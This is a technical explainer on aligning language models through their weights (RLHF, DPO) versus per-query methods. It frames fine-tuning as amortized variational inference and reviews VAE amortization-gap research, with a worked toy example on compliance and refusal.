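# Aligning a language model in its weights or at each query: amortization, reliability and cost

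## Two places to put values: the weights or the query

Aligning a language model means making its answers follow values the developer has chosen, such as honesty or a refusal to help with crimes. The developer can do this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, which affects every later answer. The developer can also leave the weights alone and act when a query arrives, for example by drawing several answers and returning only the best. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) sorts recent methods into these two groups, called training-time and inference-time alignment, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes the same division.

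Statisticians with many related problems to solve face a similar choice. They can train one network to answer all of them, which they call amortized inference, or solve each one from scratch. The analogy is exact for the most common kind of alignment training, and a short derivation shows why.

### Training a policy

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a response, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

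A model that has only been pretrained on internet text is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then rambled about governors, senators and plant breeders' rights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 such prompts in the first stage of training InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose training method ChatGPT later followed.

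Writing a good answer takes more work than comparing answers, so the InstructGPT team asked its roughly 40 contract labelers to rank several outputs for the same prompt, then trained a second network to predict the rankings. This network, called a reward model, takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score, r(x,y). The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, which gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

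Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. The policy answers prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the untuned model of the same size, 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing examples of instructions well followed, labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. This is an early comparison between intervening in the weights and intervening at the query, but it compares a whole training pipeline with one fixed prompt, so it provides little evidence about what a search at each query could have done.

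### The distribution that training aims at

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that when reward is the only objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and it follows even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

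RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Here E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and the quantity averaged is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the reference policy splits its answers evenly between two responses and the new policy splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters.

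The KL-regularized objective, which training tries to maximize on average over prompts, is

E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The number β sets the penalty for each nat of KL divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's outputs.

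To find the policy that maximizes the objective, write out the divergence and take −β outside the average:

−β·E_π[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β ]

The last two terms in the bracket amount to minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Those products are positive, but over all responses they do not add up to one. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it, and they form a proper distribution:

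π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*. This optimum is the target distribution, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

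Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a courteous one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the courteous answer one point higher. The target distribution then gives the courteous answer a probability of 15% with β = 2, 45% with β = 0.5, and 86% with β = 0.25. A response that the reference policy never gives has probability zero at any β, however high its score.

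The same formula yields a shorter way to train. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving a formula that predicts people's choices from the policy alone. A developer can then fit the policy to recorded comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. On sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed as well as PPO or better. Both methods change the weights to approximate π*.

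### Why this counts as variational inference

Computing π* exactly from its formula is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, nobody finds π* by enumeration, and PPO is one way to approximate it.

Korbak and colleagues recognized this as a problem of Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution on evidence to reach a posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Statisticians often cannot compute a posterior, so they use one of two broad kinds of method. Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Sampling methods produce draws that behave roughly as if they came from the posterior,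 without ever representing it.

RLHF belongs to the first family. The manageable distributions are all those that the network can express as its weights vary, and raising the objective is equivalent to lowering KL(π‖π*). The paper also derives the objective as a lower bound. Let exp(r) be the probability that a response counts as good, which requires rewards that are never positive. The log-probability that the reference policy produces a good response is then log Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)). By Jensen's inequality, this is at least E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref), the training objective with β = 1. Statisticians call this kind of bound an evidence lower bound, and variational inference works by raising it.

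Methods that act at the query are forms of sampling. The simplest is filtering, which discards an unacceptable response and draws another. Training and filtering can pursue the same target, and an aligned system can fail in two ways. First, the target may be wrong because the reward model doesn't match what people want. Even the human judgments behind it are noisy, since the InstructGPT paper reports that labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time. Second, the target may be right but the system may approximate it poorly. The choice between weights and query mainly affects the second failure, although a bad reward model can hurt one method more than the other.

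The Bayesian reading has limits. Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model. It also depends on the penalty, because with β = 0 only reward counts and the reference policy no longer serves as a prior. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent works that report better performance with β = 0. This is in tension with Korbak and colleagues' view that the penalty accounts for the success of RLHF, though they granted in a footnote that collapse does less harm in a task like translation, where one may care only about the single best output.

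The update can also happen before fine-tuning. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) reports experiments in which using human preferences during pretraining tended to work better than introducing them only at supervised fine-tuning.

### Paying once

Ordinary fine-tuning is amortized because it produces one set of weights and applies it to every prompt. Variational inference does not require this sharing. In principle, a developer could fit a separate policy to π* for each prompt, but this would take an enormous amount of compute.

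To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the technical use of the word to variational inference and gives a general definition. It starts with a family of optimization problems, one for each context x, each with a solution y*(x). A solver finds the solutions one at a time. An amortized method trains a model to predict y*(x) directly from x, so after one compute-intensive round of training, each new solution takes a single pass through a network. In one of Amos's examples, solving a batch of 1,024 problems from scratch took 8 seconds, and the trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. When the batch recurs millions of times, this reduces computing time from a month to a few hours.

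Fine-tuning fits the definition, with prompts as contexts and π* at each prompt as the solution. After training, the model answers without using the reward model, so Amos calls it fully amortized. In his account, such models work best when solutions are predictable from the context, each solution is small (hundreds or thousands of numbers) and the contexts don't vary too widely. A general-purpose chatbot meets none of these conditions well, which is a reason to expect some loss of quality from sharing one network across all prompts. Statisticians call this loss the amortization gap.

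Beren Millidge brought the distinction into AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A direct optimizer computes a new answer for each situation, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from past problems to their solutions and applies it to new problems.

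Millidge argues that amortized optimizers are likely to be much safer overall than direct ones. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the objective it pursues. An amortized optimizer is limited by how far its network generalizes. Its behaviour should stay close to what it did in training, which makes the training data as important as the reward. He expects future AI to combine both kinds.

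This argument is conceptual, with no experiments to support it, and readers of the post found weaknesses. A network trained on solutions may learn to search internally, in which case a system that appears amortized contains a direct optimizer. Millidge acknowledged this possibility but thought it would be hard to achieve in a single pass through a network of fixed depth. Another commenter noted that a developer can use extra computing power to generate training data, and that a large enough dataset will include the strange solutions a direct search would have found. The claim that amortized systems behave in familiar ways therefore depends on what the dataset contains and assumes that the network generalizes predictably from it.

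### Two questions, often run together

The common labels "training-time" and "inference-time" show whether an intervention changes the weights or acts at run time, but not whether it does fresh computation for each query. A system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, acts at run time and leaves the weights alone. But the developer writes it once, and nobody looks for a better one when a new question comes in. The same is true of a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity as it runs. Best-of-n does fresh computation for each query, because the system draws n responses to the prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

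| Method | Changes the weights? | Fresh search or reasoning for each query? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (RLHF, DPO) | Yes | No | Amortized alignment |
| System prompt | No | No | Fixed run-time steering |
| Steering vector | No | No | Fixed run-time steering |
| Best-of-n | No | Yes | Per-query alignment |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Only if training instils it | Yes | Per-query, often on top of trained weights |

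The third column covers only the extra computation used to find a good response to a particular prompt. It leaves out the computation that every response needs, including what a long system prompt adds.

Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is hard to place in either category. Millidge's post describes it as a very basic form of direct optimization, since the model works on the problem in front of it. A prompt alone can elicit it, but developers now also train models to do it. Lambert describes how DeepSeek built its R1 model with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Training such a model to reason takes compute once, and the model uses more compute each time it reasons about a query.

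Methods can also move from one row to another. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a developer draws perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each training prompt, keeps those that the reward model scores highest and fine-tunes the model on them. Best-of-n uses the same sampling and scoring steps, but rejection sampling does them before deployment, and the finished model generates only one response to each query.

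## How the amortization gap was found and measured

Researchers first measured the amortization gap in the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model far smaller than a chatbot and usually trained on small images. The gap is the loss in quality from sharing one network across all images. It is easy to measure in a VAE because a researcher can compare the network's one-pass answer for any image with the best answer computed for that image alone.

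### The encoder and the answer it approximates

A VAE treats each image x as generated from a short hidden description z, a list of perhaps 50 numbers. The model draws z from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, the prior p(z), and a network called the decoder turns z into a probability for every possible image, p(x|z). Training the decoder requires knowing which descriptions could plausibly have produced each training image. The posterior p(z|x) provides this, but computing it exactly means summing over every possible z, which is as impractical as summing over every possible response to find π*.

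A VAE therefore relies on variational inference, usually with factorized Gaussians as the family of candidates q(z|x). A factorized Gaussian gives each number in z its own independent bell curve, so that a list of means and variances describes the whole distribution. The evidence lower bound scores a candidate:

L[q] = E_q[ log p(x,z) − log q(z|x) ]

Because p(x,z) equals p(x)·p(z|x), this rearranges to

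log p(x) = L[q] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, so raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. The image corresponds to the prompt, the description to the response, the posterior to the target distribution π*, and log p(x) to log Z(x).

There are two ways to find q. The older one starts with arbitrary means and variances for each image and improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises L fastest. The number of quantities to fit then grows in proportion to the dataset, and every new image needs a fresh optimization, as Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai (2022) point out in *Amortized Variational Inference*. A VAE instead trains a second network, the encoder, on all the images together. The encoder takes an image and outputs its means and variances in a single pass.

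In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) trained a VAE with only two hidden numbers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that they could plot L for one digit as a surface over a plane. The encoder's single pass produced a point near the maximum but not on it. Gradient ascent got closer, but it took many steps and depended on a well-chosen step size.

### Splitting the loss in two

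An encoder can fall short of the true posterior because it chose badly within its family or because nothing in the family fits. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the two. Let q be the encoder's output for an image and q* the member of the family that maximizes L for that image. Then

log p(x) − L[q] = ( log p(x) − L[q*] ) + ( L[q*] − L[q] )

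The left side is the inference gap, the total shortfall. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even with the best member of the family. The second is the amortization gap, the extra loss from using the encoder's output instead of optimizing for the image. A posterior with two peaks produces an approximation gap because a single bell curve cannot cover both well. If the posterior is close to a bell curve but the encoder puts its curve in the wrong place, the loss comes from amortization.

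Measuring the gaps takes three numbers for each image. L[q] is easy to estimate, and Cremer and colleagues did so by averaging over 5,000 draws from the encoder's distribution. For L[q*], they optimized the means and variances for each image separately, without the encoder, starting from the prior and continuing until the bound stopped improving. Because this was slow, they used 1,000 images from each of the two simpler datasets and 100 from the hardest.

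The remaining number, log p(x), cannot be computed exactly, so they computed two lower bounds and kept the higher. The first uses descriptions drawn from the encoder's distribution, each weighted by p(x,z)/q(z|x). The second, annealed importance sampling, moves samples from the prior towards the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. It does not use the encoder, so a poor encoder cannot distort it. On images simulated from the models, where an upper bound is also available, the annealed estimate was within 0.1 nats of the upper bound for the two simpler datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest.

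Errors in this procedure would mostly make the amortization gap look too small. If the optimization for an image stops short of the true q*, the measured L[q*] is too low, and some of the amortization gap is counted as approximation gap.

The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing) and 3-bit CIFAR (color photographs reduced to one bit per color channel in each pixel). Cremer and colleagues trained each model with either the factorized Gaussian or a more flexible family, which reshapes a Gaussian through a series of learned transformations. They measured the gaps on training images, in nats per image.

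| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Factorized Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

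With the factorized Gaussian, amortization accounted for 48% of the loss on MNIST, 58% on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on CIFAR. The flexible family nearly eliminated the approximation gap on CIFAR, but the amortization gap grew by almost 5 nats. Much VAE research at the time went into richer families of distributions, which addressed the smaller part of the loss on the harder images.

These encoders' task was easy by Amos's standards for amortization, since each solution was only 100 numbers (a mean and a variance for each of 50 hidden quantities). There was still an amortization gap, even on the training images.

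### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The obvious way to reduce the amortization gap is to use a bigger encoder. Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 units to 500 and retrained. With the factorized Gaussian, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, but the approximation gap did not shrink.

A flexible family can reduce the amortization gap as well as the approximation gap. To show this, the team trained a VAE on MNIST, froze the decoder so that the true posteriors could not change, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. With the factorized Gaussian, such an encoder had an amortization gap of 43.22 nats. Adding the learned transformations cut this to 12.86, while the approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.43. The transformations have their own parameters, which helped make up for the encoder's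 limited capacity. Gains that some earlier papers credited to a better family may therefore have come from better amortization.

The gains from a larger encoder did not carry over fully to new images. The team trained on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and tracked the gaps on both training and held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same on both, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder, learning details of the training images that did not help with others. Models with a larger encoder and with a flexible family assigned similar probabilities to the held-out images, but the larger encoder's own bound on those images was much worse. Cremer and colleagues note that this matters only to someone who needs fast answers, because anyone else can ignore the encoder and optimize for each new image.

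They also found that the approximation gap depends on the decoder, which complicates the table's results. A VAE trains the decoder together with the encoder, so the decoder can adapt its posteriors to the family in use. On the same MNIST digits, the best factorized Gaussian for an image fell 1.43 nats short of log p(x) in the model trained with factorized Gaussians, but 24.6 nats short in the model trained with the flexible family, because that training had not required the decoder to keep its posteriors simple. Decoders with more capacity adapted further. The approximation gap was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder and 1.63 nats with four.

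So amortization dominates these measurements partly because training the decoder had already removed much of the approximation gap. Nothing equivalent happens in RLHF with a fixed reward model and reference policy, because they determine π* before training begins. The relative sizes of the two gaps in a VAE are therefore weak evidence about their relative sizes in a language model.

### An argument for a weaker encoder

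If the encoder's shortfall affects what the decoder learns, closing the gap may not always be desirable. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, argued that limiting the encoder on purpose can produce a better model. They rewrote VAE training as maximizing

average log p(x) − (smallest average KL divergence that any allowed encoder can reach)

The subtracted term penalizes decoders whose posteriors are hard for the encoder to predict. Restricting the encoder to smooth functions, which give similar outputs for similar images, pushes the decoder towards smoothness too. This can stop the decoder from memorizing a small training set.

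One of their methods adds random noise to each image before the encoder receives it but scores the output against the posterior for the clean image, which pushes the encoder to give similar outputs for neighboring images. Another caps the size of the encoder's weights. On MNIST test images, partial use of the noise method lowered the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), from 86.93 to 86.46 nats and the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the negative log-likelihood fell by 1 nat even though the inference gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56.

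Shu and colleagues also trained a larger encoder on MNIST, with no noise or cap, and the model performed worse. Negative log-likelihood on test images rose from 86.93 to 87.43, and the inference gap rose from 8.54 to 11.32. They present this as a correction to Cremer and colleagues, who had found that a larger encoder overfit without harming the likelihood of new images.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from whether each team measured the gap on training images or on new ones. A bigger encoder can shrink the gap on training images and widen it on new ones, and both papers contain evidence of the widening. They do disagree about whether an overfitted encoder also damages the decoder. Shu and colleagues chose datasets with relatively little training data, where regularization helps most, and the gains in likelihood were mostly between half a nat and one nat. The result is good evidence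 that a smaller gap on training data need not mean a better model, but it does not show that weak encoders are best when data are plentiful.

### Gaps that come from the design

Even a larger network can only use the information it receives. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, studied VAEs for sequences such as traffic measurements and drone flights. The encoder in these models often receives only past observations, although the true posterior also depends on later ones. It must then give the same approximate posterior to every sequence with the same past, even if their later observations differ.

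The compromise can fit every case badly. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and their true posteriors are bell curves of width 1 centered on −3 and 3. The shared answer with the lowest average KL divergence is a bell curve of the same width centered on 0, where neither posterior has much probability. Bayer and colleagues call this loss the conditioning gap. It remains even with a perfect encoder and an unlimited family of distributions, and disappears only when the missing information would not have changed the posterior.

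An encoder can also receive all the data and discard part of it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that take in n data points and predict the function behind them, and it derives the gap mathematically for a common design that averages a list of features over the points. The average loses information about how the features vary together, which the uncertainty in the answer depends on, so part of the amortization gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Averaging products of pairs of features keeps that information, and this part of the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/n². In experiments the gap shrank roughly as n^(−0.81) with the first design and n^(−1.75) with the second, so a modest change to the architecture removed most of a loss that extra training would not have removed.

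Training one network to cover more cases can also make it less accurate. *CogFormer* (2026) reports on networks that amortize over whole families of statistical models, where earlier networks each handled a single model. Errors in the estimated parameters stayed within about 15% of those from a network dedicated to one model. The estimates for individual parameters looked very similar, but a trained classifier could detect differences in how the parameters varied together. The gap shrank when the researchers gave the broad network more simulated training data. A developer who wants to cover more cases can therefore accept some loss of accuracy or reduce that loss with more training data.

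### Starting from a guess and refining it

A researcher who wants both speed and accuracy can start from the encoder's output and optimize from there. Several groups tried this before 2018. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, identified a flaw in how these earlier hybrids trained their encoders. One trained the encoder to make its first guess as good as possible, as if no refinement would follow. Another trained it to imitate the refined answer. Neither trained it to produce a guess that a few steps of optimization could turn into a good answer, which was what the hybrids needed.

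Their semi-amortized VAE trains for that job directly. Write λ for the list of means and variances that describes q. For each training example x:

1. The encoder produces a first guess, λ₀.
2. Gradient ascent refines the guess for this example alone, K times: λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α·∇L(λₖ), where α is the step size and ∇L is the direction in which the bound rises fastest.
3. The decoder's weights change to raise the bound at the final answer, L(λ_K).
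4. The encoder's weights change to raise L(λ_K) as well, taking into account how a different first guess would have altered every later step.

The last step is the new part. With a single refinement, the chain rule gives

dL(λ₁)/dλ₀ = (I + αH)·dL(λ₁)/dλ₁

Here I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the bound at λ₀, which describes how the slope changes as λ₀ moves. With K refinements, the calculation runs through all of them, from last to first. Building H in full would take a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues approximated its effect by comparing the slope at two nearby points.

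To test inference separately from learning, they built an artificial problem in which they knew the true generator. A small network with random weights turned two hidden numbers into sequences of five tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. They held this generator fixed and compared ways of inferring the hidden numbers. The methods that refine their estimates used 20 steps. The figures are upper bounds on negative log-likelihood, in nats, so lower is better.

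| Method | Upper bound | Excess over the estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 21.77 | 2.14 |
| Per-case optimization from a random start | 22.33 | 2.70 |
| Encoder's guess, then per-case optimization | 20.13 | 0.50 |
| Estimated true value | 19.63 | – |

Twenty steps of optimization from a random start did worse than the encoder's single pass. The amortization gap is the encoder's shortfall from the best possible answer for each case, which a search with a limited budget may not find. Twenty steps starting from the encoder's guess removed about three quarters of the encoder's excess. When the researchers also had to learn the generator, this hybrid still did best at 25.21 (lower is better), but per-case optimization, at 25.82, now beat the encoder alone, at 27.06.

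Kim and colleagues report in a footnote that they had to clip the gradients for stable training, which means scaling them down whenever they exceeded a set size. Without clipping, the model came to depend too much on refinement, and the encoder's first guesses became poor. Such a system could seem to work well with refinement but do badly once someone turned it off to save time. As another safeguard, they suggested rewarding the encoder for the quality of every intermediate answer as well as the last.

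### Refinement in training and refinement in use

On real text, the semi-amortized model also avoided posterior collapse, a known problem in VAEs for text in which the encoder returns the prior for every input. The hidden description then carries no information, and the decoder works as an ordinary language model. On questions and answers from Yahoo, the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the prior was 0.01 nats for the plain VAE, which had collapsed, and 7.19 nats for the semi-amortized model. The semi-amortized model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among at each position, was 60.4, compared with 62.5 for the plain VAE and 61.6 for a language model with no hidden description.

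That gain could have come from the extra computation at test time. To check, Kim and colleagues discarded the encoders and optimized from random starts on the test data. Forty steps brought the plain VAE only to 62.3, so refinement at test time alone could not match what refinement during training had achieved. The semi-amortized model kept part of its gain even without refinement at test time, reaching 62.0, which was better than the plain VAE. Refinement during training had changed what the decoder learned. Running more steps at test time than in training gave no improvement.

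The gains were smaller for images. On Omniglot, the plain VAE's upper bound was 90.43 nats, and the semi-amortized model with 20 steps lowered the bound to 90.05. Eighty steps from a random start gave 90.27, worse than ten steps in the semi-amortized model. Refinement helped most when the networks were weak. With a simple encoder, it gained 1.87 nats when the decoder had one layer and 0.31 when it had twelve. The advantage was about the same with a quarter of the training data as with all of it, although Kim and colleagues had expected refinement to help more when data were scarce, since an encoder trained on few examples should generalize badly.

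All this makes training slower, because every refinement step means another pass back through the decoder. Marino and colleagues tried to make each step count for more. In place of a fixed rule for moving λ, they trained a network to propose the move:

λₜ₊₁ = f(∇L(λₜ), λₜ)

The network takes the current answer and the slope of the bound, and returns a better answer. It still works on one example at a time, but learning how to improve an answer is amortized over all the examples. Such models reportedly outperformed standard encoders on image and text benchmarks.

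Another way to correct an encoder is to sample around its output. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, work on models of how drugs behave in different patients. Regulators and developers compare these models by their likelihood, so a lower bound is not enough. For each patient, their algorithm draws several candidates around the encoder's output and gives more weight to those that better fit the model and the patient's data. They proved that it converges to stationary points of the true likelihood, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, without assuming anything about how well the encoder was trained. Each candidate requires an extra run of the decoder.

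### Getting the benefit in a single pass

Refinement at each query loses some of the encoder's speed advantage. In *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders*, Kim and Pavlovic (2020) made the correction during training instead. They start with an ordinary encoder and train a second one to add to it. The second encoder is trained both to raise the bound and to differ from the existing answer, so it tends to cover plausible descriptions that the first missed. The final answer is a weighted mixture of the two, with weights that depend on the image. A few more encoders can be added in the same way, and at test time they all run in parallel in one pass.

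On MNIST with 20 hidden numbers, the mixture of five encoders had a test log-likelihood of 945.0 and the plain VAE had 930.7. (Higher is better. The scores are on a different scale from those above because these models treat pixels as continuous values.) The semi-amortized VAE scored between 921.2 and 932.0 depending on the number of refinement steps, and more steps did not reliably help. In a separate timing test with 50 hidden numbers, the plain VAE took 3.6 milliseconds on a batch of 128 MNIST images, the mixture took 4.8, and the semi-amortized VAE took 9.7 with one step and 60.8 with eight.

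The speed advantage follows from the design, but the accuracy comparison may be unfair to refinement. Kim and Pavlovic fixed the step size at 0.001 and used at most eight steps, whereas Kim and colleagues used a step size of 1.0, with momentum, for ten or twenty steps. On a black-and-white version of MNIST, refinement did beat the plain VAE at every number of steps, and the mixture led the best refined model by about half a nat.

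## The amortization gap of a fine-tuned language model

In the comparison between RLHF and a VAE, the prompt corresponds to the image and π* to the posterior. The fine-tuned weights correspond to the encoder, since they give an approximation to π* for every prompt without searching. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) used the word "amortizing" for training a language model to match a target distribution. With these substitutions, the loss on a single prompt splits up much as the loss on a single image did.

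### The shortfall on one prompt

The derivation of the target distribution gave the training objective on a prompt x as a ceiling minus a shortfall:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

A fine-tuned policy π_θ with weights θ therefore falls short of the ceiling β·log Z(x) by exactly β·KL(π_θ‖π*). This holds for each prompt separately, so a policy that comes close to the ceiling on average can still fall far short on particular prompts.

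Researchers cannot infer the shortfall from the reward alone, because the ceiling differs from prompt to prompt. If a reward model adds five points to every response to one prompt, the ceiling on that prompt rises by five and the shortfall stays the same. The policy may already be optimal on a prompt with low scores. Measuring the full shortfall requires estimating Z(x).

### Three sources of loss

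Write J(θ) for the objective on prompt x under weights θ. Let θ_x be the weights that do best on this prompt alone, θ_all the weights that do best on average over the training prompts, and θ the weights that training actually produces. Then

β·log Z(x) − J(θ) = [ β·log Z(x) − J(θ_x) ] + [ J(θ_x) − J(θ_all) ] + [ J(θ_all) − J(θ) ]

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. The third is the loss from incomplete training, for instance because the developer stopped early or PPO converged to poor weights.

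Cremer and colleagues compared each image's optimum with the trained encoder's output, so their amortization gap includes incomplete training. Separating incomplete training from the rest of the gap is useful because more training can fix only that part. The third bracket can be negative on a single prompt, since imperfect training may favor that prompt at the expense of others, but its average over the training prompts cannot be negative.

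All three brackets assume that the reward model's scores are correct, so none of them measures the harm caused by errors in the reward model. Those errors also affect a per-query method that uses the same reward model.

### Fitting a single prompt

A VAE has an approximation gap because its family of distributions is restricted. Generating text from left to right imposes no such restriction, because any distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities. For π*, those probabilities are

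π*(next token | prefix) = π_ref(next token | prefix) · W(prefix + next token) / W(prefix)

The prefix is the prompt and the response so far. W(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. A token becomes more likely if it tends to lead to high-reward endings.

Computing W exactly means summing over every possible ending. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that an autoregressive model, which generates one token at a time, never computes this sum and relies on a learned network to supply the result. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes an exact one-to-one correspondence between autoregressive models and energy-based models, which score whole responses as π* does. The correspondence covers arbitrary functions, but a network of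 fixed size can represent only some of them. Korbak and colleagues also note that π* may be a distribution that a given language model cannot express.

This limit should matter little when the network is trained for only one prompt. The network starts as the reference policy, so it needs to learn only how π* differs from it, and only for prefixes that π* is likely to produce. Suppose the prompt asks for a difficult calculation and the reward model gives the correct answer a higher reward. The network might be unable to do the calculation while it generates, but weights fitted to that one prompt could store the answer. A model with billions of parameters has more than enough capacity for this, although a long, open-ended response has so many likely prefixes that some error would remain. This argument is based on reasoning about what networks can store, and no experiment has confirmed it for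 large models.

### Two prompts and one policy

A small example shows how the amortization gap arises. Let β = 1, and suppose the reference policy complies with each of two prompts 90% of the time and otherwise refuses. Prompt A is a harmless question that mentions a weapon, so complying earns a reward of +1 and refusing −1. Prompt B asks for help building the weapon, so complying earns −2 and refusing +2.

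On A, the reweighted values are 0.9·e¹ = 2.446 for complying and 0.1·e⁻¹ = 0.037 for refusing. Dividing the first by their sum gives π* a compliance probability of 0.985. On B, the values are 0.9·e⁻² = 0.122 and 0.1·e² = 0.739, and the compliance probability is 0.142.

Suppose the network cannot tell the prompts apart and they occur equally often in training. It must then give both the same probability of complying, so only the average rewards matter, which are −0.5 for complying and +0.5 for refusing. The values become 0.9·e^(−0.5) = 0.546 and 0.1·e^(0.5) = 0.165, so the best shared probability is 0.768. The losses below are in nats.

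| Policy | Compliance on A | Compliance on B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.78 |
| Best policy that cannot tell A from B | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Separate optimum for each prompt | 0.985 | 0.142 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training reduces the average loss by only 0.06 nats. The result for A is worse than before, and the model still complies with the dangerous request about three-quarters of the time.

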